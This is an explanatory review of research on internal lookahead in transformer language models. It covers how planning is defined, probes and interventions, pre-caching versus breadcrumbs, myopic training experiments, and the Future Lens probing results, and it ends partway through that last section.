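# Do Language Models Plan Ahead? Internal Lookahead in Networks Trained to Predict the Next Token

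## What would it mean for a next-token predictor to plan ahead?

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers train it on this one task, using a very large body of writing. To produce new text, they run it repeatedly, adding one small piece each time. This procedure has no planning step, but the output often looks planned. Models finish rhyming couplets, and they write "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "bookkeeper", even though the article comes first. Researchers have therefore searched the networks for *lookahead*, meaning any internal computation at one point in a text that carries information about what comes after the next piece, and have found plenty of it. Whether it counts as planning depends on which of several definitions one uses and on how the networks work.

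### From text to probabilities

Language models process text as *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Each family of models has its own vocabulary of tokens and splits text differently. Ma and Rui (2026) note in *Where's the Plan?* that Qwen3 and Llama-3 models treat a comma plus a line break as one token, while Gemma-3 models treat them as two. Each token has a numbered *position* in the text.

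Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. At each position, a transformer turns the token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it up through a stack of *layers*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum, which it calls the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the sum and adds its own result, which stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The value of the residual stream at one position and one layer is the *hidden state*, which almost every experiment on lookahead examines. Gemma-3-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers and hidden states of 5,376 numbers each. The network converts the last layer's hidden state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

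A layer has two parts. The feedforward block, or MLP, transforms the hidden state at a single position without access to any other. The second part is *attention*. An attention head gives the present position and each earlier one a weight, takes the weighted average of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the present hidden state. Inside the network, this is the only way one position can read another. Position 10 can read position 4 but not the reverse, and a layer can fetch only what lower layers wrote at the earlier position. There is an incentive to use this route well because, as Wu, Morris and Levine observe in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), a language model does a fixed amount of processing on each token, so a hard computation may not fit into the position that needs its result.

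Training lowers the *cross-entropy loss*. At each position, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. Suppose a text continues with "an accountant". The model gives "an" a probability of 0.5 and then, with "an" as part of its input, gives "accountant" a probability of 0.8. The two losses are 0.693 and 0.223 nats, which add up to 0.916. This equals −ln 0.4, where 0.4 is the probability of the whole phrase (0.5 × 0.8).

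By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text of any length is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Every distribution over texts, including texts that people planned carefully, therefore has a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, use this fact to answer the popular objection that predicting one token at a time prevents a model from modelling planned text. They also argue that on certain tasks training fails to find the right predictor.

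They also stress the difference between training and use. In training, which uses *teacher forcing*, the model always sees the true preceding text, even where it would have written something else. In *sampling*, the model draws a token from its own probabilities, and that token becomes the input at the next position. A bad guess at "an" increases the loss during training, but the model still receives the true article as its next input, whereas in sampling it has to continue from its mistake.

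Sampling adds a second link between positions, the written token itself, so a model can write out a plan before acting on it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call this explicit planning, and they call planning that exists only in hidden activations implicit. What follows concerns only implicit planning.

A model trained only to predict text is a *base model*. Companies usually then tune it on instructions and dialogue, or with rewards for good answers, so we cannot attribute everything the tuned model does to next-token prediction. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, worked mainly with instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models but also tested the base versions on two of their tasks. Tuning evidently affected foresight, but did not always increase it. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", but the tuned models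 were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a small subtraction.

### Three claims under one word

*Planning* has many meanings in this literature. *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, classifies them along seven axes, including how far ahead a model looks, how specifically it represents the future, and whether it reasons backward from an end point. In discussions of experiments on next-token predictors, most of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish three claims.

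In the weakest sense of planning ahead, information about later text can be read from a model's hidden state. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on the hidden states of prompts, before the model had written anything, to predict the length of the coming response, the characters a story would choose and how confident an answer would be. They call this emergent planning. The result shows that the information is present but leaves open what the model does with it.

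A second claim is that the model computes information that is irrelevant to the next token and stores it for use at later positions. Wu and colleagues call this *pre-caching*. Their rival account, *breadcrumbs*, is that the features most useful for predicting the next token also happen to be useful later. Under both accounts, hidden states should contain information about later text, so decoding that text from them doesn't show which account is right. Wu and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by changing how they trained the model.

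The remaining claim, which is closest to the everyday sense of planning, is that a representation of a later word shapes the words that come before it. Take the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose that in similar text "an accountant" follows 70 per cent of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20 per cent and "a clerk" 10 per cent. The ideal probability for "an" is then 0.7, and a model that hasn't memorised the sentence has no obvious way to arrive at that figure without information about the nouns. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a mechanism of this kind in three small models. Where the article is due, the model predicts the word that will follow it and uses that word's first sound to choose "a" or "an".

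Pre-caching, or storing work for later positions, differs from using a future word to shape earlier ones in which predictions it improves. A representation of "accountant" at the word "is" improves the next prediction, so training on the loss at that position directly reinforces it. Pre-caching by definition does not help the next prediction, so it can be reinforced only through the loss at some later position. A model incapable of pre-caching could therefore still write "an" because it represents "accountant" as an upcoming word, and a model could store a great deal for later without any future word influencing the present one.

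The same representation can also do both at different positions. For example, a model might settle on a rhyme at the end of a line of verse, where the rhyme doesn't help it predict the first word of the next line. At that position, the representation is stored work. Halfway through the next line, the model might use it to choose a phrase that leads up to the rhyme, so a future word is affecting the present choice. The labels therefore describe what a representation does at a given position.

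### Two conditions and three test cases

Hanna and Ameisen turn the strongest claim into a definition with two conditions. Given a prompt of *n* tokens, a model plans if it has an internal representation of some token or concept *t* that meets both:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce *t* at a position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so that *t* is not simply the next token.
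- *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to produce a context that licenses *t*, that is, earlier words that lead up to it and make room for it.

Their own examples show what the conditions exclude. The first is a model that always outputs the same token. A probe trained on its hidden states would perfectly predict the token a hundred places ahead, even if those states contained nothing of interest, because the answer never varies. Yet no step of the model's operation depends on a later token.

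A model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is a slightly more awkward case for the definition than the constant token. Its hidden state at "2" carries information about the later "8", because the current number determines all the later ones, but the model only ever needs to add two. If an experimenter changed the internal representation of the current number, every later number would change too, which satisfies forward planning on a loose reading. The backward planning requirement excludes the counter, which produces 4 because 2 came before and would do so even if the sequence were about to stop.

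The most instructive of the three examples is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" already at the position of "Texas", and it would be planning forward if deleting that representation stopped it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. For backward planning, the representation would also have to cause the model to write "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this unlikely, since anyone can predict "is" after "The capital of Texas" without knowing the city. If they are right, the representation of "Austin" at "Texas" is stored for later use and doesn't influence the word in between. In the accountant sentence, by contrast, the representation of the later word is used immediately to choose the article.

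Maar and colleagues define the same two terms differently. For them, forward planning is creating representations that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning is using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They require a causal effect only for *successful* planning, in which the representation must causally affect the goal token and the intermediate tokens must raise that token's probability. The 	requirement on intermediate tokens usefully sharpens Hanna and Ameisen's "licenses", which is hard to measure because many phrases are compatible with a word without making it more likely. In what follows, forward and backward planning have Hanna and Ameisen's stricter, causal meaning.

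### What a probe shows and what an intervention shows

Researchers cannot determine from behaviour alone whether a model meets the conditions. The LessWrong survey gives the example of two robots that each move a mile north every day, one heading for the North Pole and the other with no destination. Researchers therefore have to examine the model's internals, which they usually do in one of four ways.

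A *probe* is a small separate model, often a single linear map. Researchers train it to predict a property, such as the token three positions ahead, from the language model's hidden states at a given position and layer. Its accuracy on new texts measures how well the property can be read from those states.

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from a run on another prompt. If this moves the output towards the output for the other prompt, the replacement state carried information that the model uses.

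*Steering* adds a vector to a hidden state without replacing it. Maar and colleagues compute their vector by averaging the hidden states of lines that rhyme one way, subtracting the average for lines that rhyme another way, and multiplying the difference by 1.5. They add it at only one token, then let the model continue writing.

Building a *feature circuit* takes more preparation. Researchers first train a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that imitates a feedforward block using a large set of *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally represents one concept. Researchers then compute how strongly each active feature affects the other features and the output, and draw the result as a graph. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect a feature has on which positions the heads attend to.

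*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) stresses that a transformer's hidden states are a function of the text it has read, so they contain no information that was not already in that text. A probe may therefore succeed because the model computed something, or because the probe learned to compute it from traces of the prompt. Comparing the probe with a predictor that sees only the text helps distinguish the two. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 2,000 stories from four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. It used probes to predict what type of event would come next in the plot, such as a change in a relationship between characters. The probes beat simple base rates for at least four events ahead, but they significantly beat both main text-only predictors only for the next event.

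A failed probe is no easier to interpret than a successful one. In a symbolic task, Sion used a probe to look for traces of the route that a model had not chosen. The probe scored 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline built from the text and the observed choice. Sion does not conclude that the model had no such representation, because the result shows only that this probe did not find one.

Even a fair and successful probe shows only that information is present in the hidden states, while both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions are about what that information causes. To test how much this difference matters, they repeated an experiment in the style of Dong and colleagues. Models were given the opening sentence of a children's story and had to continue it with a sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of the four most common animals was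 coming. For Llama-3-8B, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the hidden states at that token, at every layer at once, with those from a different story. For every model, the animal changed to the other story's animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases it did not change at all.

This is strong evidence that the readable animal was not a decision stored at that token. It is weaker evidence that the model had not settled on an animal anywhere, because the patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged and later positions could still attend to it. The sentences the models wrote also suggest that they had not settled on one. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many animals, so it could have written them before choosing the fox.

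Other studies have also read information about upcoming text from some models without finding that those models use it. Ma and Rui could read a coming rhyme at the line break in several large models, but found only one, Gemma-3-27B, that relied on the information there. Jung and colleagues could push stories by OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model, towards or away from social events by steering along the direction their probe had found. They got no comparable control in a pilot of the same method on Gemma-4, although coming events were, if anything, easier to read in Gemma-4 than in OLMo.

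Sometimes the correlational and causal evidence agree. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of transformers that model interacting agents, first found that a running estimate of each agent's state could be read from the hidden states, and treated this as only a correlation. It then patched in estimates from a different sequence. The model's predictions shifted to fit that other sequence, and were almost as accurate for it as the model's ordinary predictions were for the original.

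Interventions can also mislead, because a vector that an experimenter inserts may change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Ma and Rui leave this possibility open for their own patching result. Removing a representation that the model produced itself is a better test of whether the model normally uses it. In their work on grammatical articles, Hanna and Ameisen do both, setting the features for a coming word to zero where the model had succeeded and multiplying them by five where it had failed.

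## Why would training on the next token reward work done for later ones?

Training reduces the combined loss over a whole text. Attention lets later positions use what earlier ones computed, so the later losses depend partly on the earlier computation, and training adjusts that computation to reduce them. This rewards pre-caching, which means storing work that only later positions will use, even though the loss at each position measures only the prediction of the next token.

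### The gradient for three positions

Training changes a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what its layers compute, using a *gradient*. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but Wu and colleagues analyse the gradient as if each position had its own copy, so that they can see where each part of the gradient comes from.

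Take a text with three predictions. The loss at position 1 depends only on copy 1. The loss at position 2 depends on copies 1 and 2, because position 2 can attend to position 1, and the loss at position 3 depends on all three copies. Write *g*(*i*, *j*) for the gradient of the loss at position *j* with respect to the copy at position *i*:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
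| Parameters at 1 | *g*(1, 1) | *g*(1, 2) | *g*(1, 3) |
| Parameters at 2 | 0 | *g*(2, 2) | *g*(2, 3) |
| Parameters at 3 | 0 | 0 | *g*(3, 3) |

The zeros are there because no position can affect an earlier one. Since the real parameters are shared, training follows the sum of the whole table:

*g*(1, 1) + *g*(2, 2) + *g*(3, 3) + *g*(1, 2) + *g*(1, 3) + *g*(2, 3)

For a text of any length, the gradient is the sum of *g*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs with *i* ≤ *j*.

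The diagonal terms, where *i* = *j*, reward a computation for improving the prediction at its own position. The off-diagonal terms reward it for improving later predictions, which is why training can encourage pre-caching. Suppose that strengthening some computation at position 1 would raise the loss there by 0.01 nats, because it takes up capacity, but would lower the loss at position 3 by 0.05 nats. The diagonal terms alone would weaken the computation. When all the terms are included, strengthening it lowers the total loss by 0.04 nats, so training strengthens it.

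A text with 64 predictions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. Even so, when Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient in training checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open language model, the diagonal part was larger throughout training.

A 2023 LessWrong post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, had made the same argument informally. It predicts that a model will use easy tokens to prepare for hard ones. For example, the word after "The Eiffel Tower" is very probably "is", and the tower's location doesn't help predict it, but the post cites experiments in which language models retrieve such facts as soon as the name appears. In the comments, readers asked whether a model with unlimited capacity would also give up accuracy on the next token for later ones. The replies said it would not, because the two uses compete only when they must share limited resources. The gradient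 does not settle the separate question of whether accuracy on later tokens counts as an aim beyond next-token prediction.

### Removing the reward

Training a model without the off-diagonal terms is one way to measure how much it depends on them. In *myopic training*, the model attends to earlier positions as usual, but the gradient of each loss cannot flow back into the computation at those positions. In the three-position example, only *g*(1, 1), *g*(2, 2) and *g*(3, 3) remain.

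In a myopic model, position 3 can still read whatever position 1 computed for its own prediction, and the model can learn which parts are useful. But training never changes the computation at position 1 to help position 3. Any help the model gets from earlier positions therefore comes from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for those positions' own predictions that also happen to be useful later.

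For the exact definition, let ℓᵢ(θ₁, …, θᵢ) be the expected loss at position *i* when each position has its own parameters. A shared setting θ̃ is myopic if choosing θ = θ̃ minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ).

Only the last slot, the present position, varies in this sum. Given the past states it has to work with, a myopic model therefore cannot improve its next-token predictions by processing the present position differently. Wu and colleagues use the idea to define two quantities:

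- The *myopia gap* is the lowest total loss that any myopic setting achieves, minus the lowest total loss that any setting achieves.
- The *local myopia bonus* of a model with parameters θ\* is the largest value, over all θ, of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ\*, …, θ\*) − ℓᵢ(θ\*, …, θ\*, θ)]. It is the improvement available to a second model that reads its past states from the first and uses all its own capacity for the next token.

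The gap measures how much pre-caching helps for a given architecture and kind of data, while the bonus measures how much accuracy a particular model loses on its current predictions by pre-caching. A task can have a large gap and almost no bonus if earlier positions have spare capacity, because they can then store work for later positions without making their own predictions worse. A model may still pre-cache when the gap is small, since a small gap shows only that some other model could do about as well without it.

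Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms converges to a myopic setting under certain conditions, one of which is that the loss is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The loss of a real neural network is not convex, so the theorem gives a reason to use the procedure but doesn't guarantee that it will reach a myopic setting.

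### A task that needs stored work

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built an artificial task with sequences of 64 positions. At position *n*, the model receives a random number *x*ₙ from a standard normal distribution and a bit that equals 1 with probability *p*. If the bit is 0, the correct output is simply *x*ₙ. If the bit is 1, the correct output is

sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀).

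The answer at position *n* does not depend on the sine of the number at *n*, so computing that sine is useless there. But it may be needed at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can solve the task by computing one sine per position in its first layer and using attention in its second to add up ten stored results. Without the stored sines, the second layer has to fetch ten raw numbers and compute a complicated function of all of them in a single feedforward block, which is much harder with the same number of parameters.

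The two kinds of training gave very different results. At *p* = 0.3, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.0030 and the myopic model a loss of 1.03. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26, so the myopic model had learned little about the sums. (The loss here is the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error and large ones less severely. Wu and colleagues divided it by *p* to make the settings comparable.)

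Lowering *p* makes a stored sine less likely to be used. At *p* = 0.01, all ten later bits are 0 about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰), so most stored sines are never used. The ordinary model still reached a loss of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic one. Training therefore rewarded storing a result even when there was only about a one in ten chance that any later position would need it.

Linear probes on the ordinary model gave results consistent with the two-step solution. After the first layer, the hidden state at position *n* contained sin(10*x*ₙ) but none of the earlier sines, which appeared only after the second layer. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because they can detect only linear relationships and the correlation between *x* and sin(10*x*) is below 10⁻²⁰.

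Multiplication gave a less artificial example. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99 per cent of the answers exactly right and the myopic model 26 per cent. They then trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The longer padding helped the ordinary model, which reached 99 per cent on the hardest problems, but the myopic model's accuracy on those problems fell from 39 to 5 per cent. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so any multiplication a model does at that position is for later tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model learned to use these positions for calculation, while the extra zeros only made the relevant digits harder for the myopic model to find.

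### How much stored work does ordinary text reward?

These tasks show that next-token training can produce pre-caching, but ordinary text may give it much less to do. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. They compared four models:

| Model | What it reads from earlier positions | Loss (nats per token) |
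|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own hidden states, trained to help all later predictions | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own hidden states, trained only to help the next prediction | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | The hidden states of the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to the past | Nothing | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12 nats. Wu and colleagues consider this small and favour the breadcrumbs account for models of this size. The bottom row of the table supports their view. Access to the past lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model gets 1.93 nats, or 94 per cent, of that reduction from features not trained for later use.

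But 0.12 nats is not negligible in language modelling. The ordinary model gives the correct token about 13 per cent more probability on average (a geometric mean). For comparison, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, trained standard transformers on educational web text and found that going from 131 to 379 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.21 nats. The comparison is rough because the data differ, but in a small model pre-caching seems to lower the loss by more than half as much as nearly tripling the number of parameters does.

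The gap also depends on the position in the text. On passages from books, the myopic GPT-2 did better than the ordinary one at the very start of a sequence, where there were few earlier tokens to read and it could use its whole capacity to predict the next one. It soon fell behind. An average over 64-token sequences includes many of these early positions, so longer texts might show a larger gap.

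Wu and colleagues also compared Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch, so they started from the published checkpoints, which had already had ordinary training. They then continued with either ordinary or myopic training on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two kinds of training grew with model size.

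This is reasonable evidence that larger models depend more on pre-caching, but weaker evidence of how large their myopia gap would be. Every myopic model in the comparison started with the pre-caching it had already learned, and 640 million more tokens may not have been enough to find the best myopic alternative. The measured gap could therefore be too small, because the model kept some of its pre-caching, or too large, because it had not yet learned to compensate for losing the rest.

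There is one other piece of evidence on scale, but it is much weaker. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with four ordinary and four myopic transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopic training barely hurt performance at the smallest size and hurt it more at larger ones, which matches the results of Wu and colleagues for both small and large models. However, the post gives no figures and presents the runs as preliminary, not as strong evidence.

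### What stored work costs the next prediction

If storing work for later tokens took much capacity away from predicting the next one, a model that didn't need to store any should predict noticeably better. The locally myopic GPT-2 didn't need to, because the ordinary model supplied all its past states, yet its loss was only 0.02 nats lower. Better training could lower the loss further, so 0.02 nats may underestimate the local myopia bonus. Still, the ordinary model seems to have gained far more from pre-caching than it lost.

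Monea and colleagues approached the same conflict by changing the architecture. They divide the gradient as Wu and colleagues do, calling the diagonal part *prediction* and the off-diagonal part *state*. In a standard transformer, both act on the same hidden states. Their modified transformer inserts an extra position after every token and makes the next-token prediction there. Later positions can attend to the original token's position at any distance, but to the inserted one only within a window of 64 tokens. This lets the original positions specialise in storing information and the inserted ones in predicting.

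The modified models had a lower loss at all five sizes. The improvement grew from 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.68 billion, which Monea and colleagues take as support for the idea that the two roles compete. But much of the improvement comes from the extra step of computation. Their control model, which has the same additional positions but uses them for both prediction and long-term storage, accounted for 0.048 of the 0.068 nats at the largest size. The remaining advantage, the part attributable to separating the roles, stayed between 0.019 and 0.021 nats at every size, so it did not grow with scale in these runs.

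Even the control partly separates the roles, because its original positions remain readable for 64 tokens and can store information over that distance. Combining the roles may therefore raise the loss by more than 0.02 nats. But two quite different experiments suggest that the increase is small, at least in models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters.

### Three routes to a feature that the next token doesn't need

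Pre-caching and breadcrumbs do not exhaust the ways in which information about later text can get into a hidden state. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that training rewards in one place will tend to run in others too. A model that learns to anticipate nouns where an article is due might, for instance, also do so where no article can follow. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this *circuit sharing*. They choose one hidden state, at a given position and layer, and divide the gradient of the whole text's loss into three parts:

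- The *direct* part flows through the chosen hidden state from the loss on the very next token.
- The *pre-cached* part also flows through that hidden state, but comes from losses at later positions that attend to it.
- The *shared* part flows through routes that bypass the chosen hidden state. It still affects what the model computes there, because the parameters are the same.

The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient. To calculate them, Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient twice, once normally and once with the flow blocked at the chosen hidden state. The second result is the shared part. Subtracting it from the first leaves the gradient that passes through the hidden state, which they split according to the loss it comes from.

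They use this division to trace the origin of individual features. They first train a model and fit a probe, which gives the feature's direction in the finished network. They then train the model again from the same starting point, on the same data in the same order. At each step they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the hidden state along that direction towards its final value, and add up these contributions over the whole run. The second run and its extra calculations make this method practical only for small models.

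The first tests used two-layer transformers and a vocabulary of three tokens. In the Majority task, ten random tokens are followed by ten tokens drawn from whichever was most frequent. In Conditioned Majority, the second half contains the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. Because the first half is random, any useful count or marker that a model keeps there helps it predict later tokens rather than the next one.

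Rofin and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training, each with shared and with separate parameters for the two halves of the sequence. Separate parameters prevent the halves from sharing circuits. All versions solved Majority, with accuracies of at least 0.96 on the first token of the second half. On Conditioned Majority, accuracy was 0.99 with ordinary training and 0.76 with myopic training, whether or not the halves shared parameters.

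The difference comes from the number of steps each task needs. Majority needs only one, because the model can look back and count the tokens when the second half begins. Conditioned Majority needs the first layer to mark each token that follows an "A" and the second layer to count the marked tokens. A mark never helps the model predict the token right after it, so only pre-caching, not circuit sharing, can teach the model to make the marks. Many other algorithms that need more than one attention layer have this form, which is a concrete reason to expect ordinary language models to do at least some pre-caching.

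Sharing can be enough for features that *are* useful somewhere. Models with neither pre-caching nor sharing had the weakest representation of the relevant features in the random half, and allowing either one strengthened it. In a network trained on Othello games, Rofin and colleagues also found that pre-caching and sharing contributed to the representation of board squares that do not affect the next legal move.

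Rofin and colleagues then turned to language, training four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten random seeds, the average loss was 2.53 nats for the ordinary models and 3.29 for the myopic ones. They conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, although they measured the accuracy of the models' predictions, not the coherence of any stories the models wrote.

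Myopic training did little harm to the models' representation of syntax. Probes for the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations worked about equally well on myopic and ordinary models. In the ordinary models, the direct part of the gradient contributed more to these features than the pre-cached part did. This makes sense because the grammatical role of the current word helps predict the next one.

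The results were different for one feature, how far into the original story each token came. The training examples were 64-token extracts, and the researchers tested whether the models represented this position. In the two middle layers, the feature came more from the pre-cached part of the gradient than from the direct part. The pre-cached contribution also appeared only partway through training, which may be when the model developed a circuit that uses the feature.

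### Why one gap is six times the other

Both studies report what myopic training costs a small language model, in the same units, yet one cost is 0.12 nats and the other 0.76. At 0.76, the ordinary model gives the correct token more than twice the probability that the myopic one does. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers | 4 layers, hidden states of 128 numbers |
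| Text | MS MARCO passages | TinyStories |
| Training | About 9,000 steps of 512 sequences | 1,000 steps of 1,024 sequences |
| Where the gradient stops | Before the key and value weights | After the key and value weights |
| Loss, ordinary and myopic | 3.28 and 3.40 | 2.53 and 3.29 |

Where the gradient stops may matter most. When an attention head reads an earlier position, it multiplies the hidden state there by two sets of weights. The *key* weights help determine how much attention the position receives, and the *value* weights determine what information it passes on. Wu and colleagues treat both as part of the later position's computation, so the gradient from the later loss stops only when it reaches the earlier hidden state. The later loss can therefore train the head to find and extract useful information from that state.

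Rofin and colleagues stop the gradient one step sooner in the backward pass, at the computed keys and values. The model then cannot learn from a later loss what to extract from an earlier position. Its key and value weights learn only from cases where a position attends to itself, and the model must apply that learning when it attends to earlier positions. This removes pre-caching but also interferes with learning to use information from earlier positions.

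This may explain much of the difference, but neither paper tests it. The stricter cut doesn't prevent all reading, since the myopic models still solved Majority. The stories may also depend more on earlier text than the MS MARCO passages do. In addition, a model that learns slowly will look worse after only 1,000 steps than it would after a longer run. Network size is a less likely explanation, because smaller models had smaller gaps in the Pythia and Conjecture experiments, while here the smaller model has the larger gap.

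Training the same network on the same text with both cuts would settle the question. Until someone does that, 0.12 is the better estimate of how much pre-caching helps a small language model, because its method lets the model learn to use breadcrumbs.

### Pre-cached features in a larger model

Retraining a large model to trace its features would be very expensive, so Rofin and colleagues developed an approximation that needs only the finished network. They applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They took its features from a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of a large set. For each feature, they chose texts in which it was strongly active, set it to zero at the token where it was most active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the tokens that followed.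 Their score is

*Q*(*w*) = total change in the later predictions ÷ change in the next prediction,

where *w* is the feature's direction and the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A feature with a low *Q* mainly affects the next token. One with a high *Q* mainly affects later tokens, as a pre-cached feature should. Rofin and colleagues show that, near the finished model, *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. It cannot recover how the feature arose earlier in training.

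After discarding features with little effect on anything, they had 14,565 left. A feature for the article "An" had a *Q* of 0.011, so nearly all its effect was immediate. By contrast, a feature for programming terms associated with class and method definitions had a *Q* of 13,711, and one for the terms of software licences had a *Q* of 1,854.

Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were common at both extremes of *Q*. The logarithm of *Q* varied more for these features (standard deviation 1.63) than for the others (1.23). Rofin and colleagues also steered the model with individual features while it generated text without a prompt. Steering with high-*Q* features produced more code and punctuation than average, but steering with low-*Q* features had no comparable effect.

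Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text needs pre-caching because a model has to keep track of structure, as a program that parses code does. That is plausible, but some of the highest scores may reflect how predictable the next token was rather than how much the feature contributes later. *Q* is a ratio, and it becomes very large whenever the change in the next prediction is close to zero. Syntax almost completely determines many tokens in code, so removing a feature just before one of them barely changes the next prediction.

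In their last experiment, Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-cached features are the ones that make upcoming text readable from Gemma's hidden states. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions past the next one from those states, then measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps relied on most. Alignment correlated negatively with *Q* at every distance, whereas the correlation should have been positive if pre-caching were the main source of readable lookahead.

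Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that lookahead does not come from implicit planning. The result supports the claim that a linear map that reads later tokens relies mostly on features that also help predict the next one. But it doesn't show that pre-caching is rare, because a model can store work that doesn't resemble any later token. In the artificial task, the model stored the sine of the current number, which is used to compute later answers but doesn't predict any of them.

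Breadcrumbs also don't rule out planning. A representation of "accountant" that leads a model to write "an" would have a low *Q*, and it would also help a linear map predict the token after the article. A model with many such features would show the same negative correlation, even though its choice of current words depended on words it had not yet written.

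## How far ahead can upcoming text be read from a model's hidden states?

In ordinary text, probes can read the next few tokens from a single hidden state, though accuracy falls quickly with each token further ahead. They can read vaguer properties, such as the subject of the next paragraph or the length of an answer, much further ahead. But in several of the studies, it is unclear how much of this a reader could have guessed from the text alone.

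### Up to four tokens ahead in GPT-J

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how well one hidden state of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, predicts what the model will write up to four tokens later. In their example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The model uses the hidden state at "in" to predict "New", but that state might also contain information about "York" and "City".

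Two kinds of linear probe were trained on GPT-J's hidden states. One maps a hidden state directly to probabilities for a later token. The other predicts the final-layer hidden state at a later position, which GPT-J's output layer then converts into a token.

They also ran GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about", and replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from "in". If GPT-J then continued with "New York City", the transplanted state carried that information. In a second version, they replaced the unrelated words with ten vectors trained to draw out as much information as possible.

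The results in *Future Lens* show how often each method's first choice matched GPT-J's own, in per cent, at the best layer for that method:

| Method | Next token | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, to vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear probe, to later hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant into fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
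| Transplant into learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

The linear probes are a better guide to the effect of distance than the transplants, because the probes' only input was the hidden state. Their results fell from about 29 to 16 per cent at longer distances, whereas the transplant results in the bottom row hardly change beyond the second token. To test a transplanted state several tokens ahead, Pal and colleagues added the true intervening tokens to the unrelated prompt. GPT-J therefore already had "New York" in its prompt when it had to produce "City", and might have predicted it without the hidden state. This probably explains why the fixed prompts did *better* further ahead.

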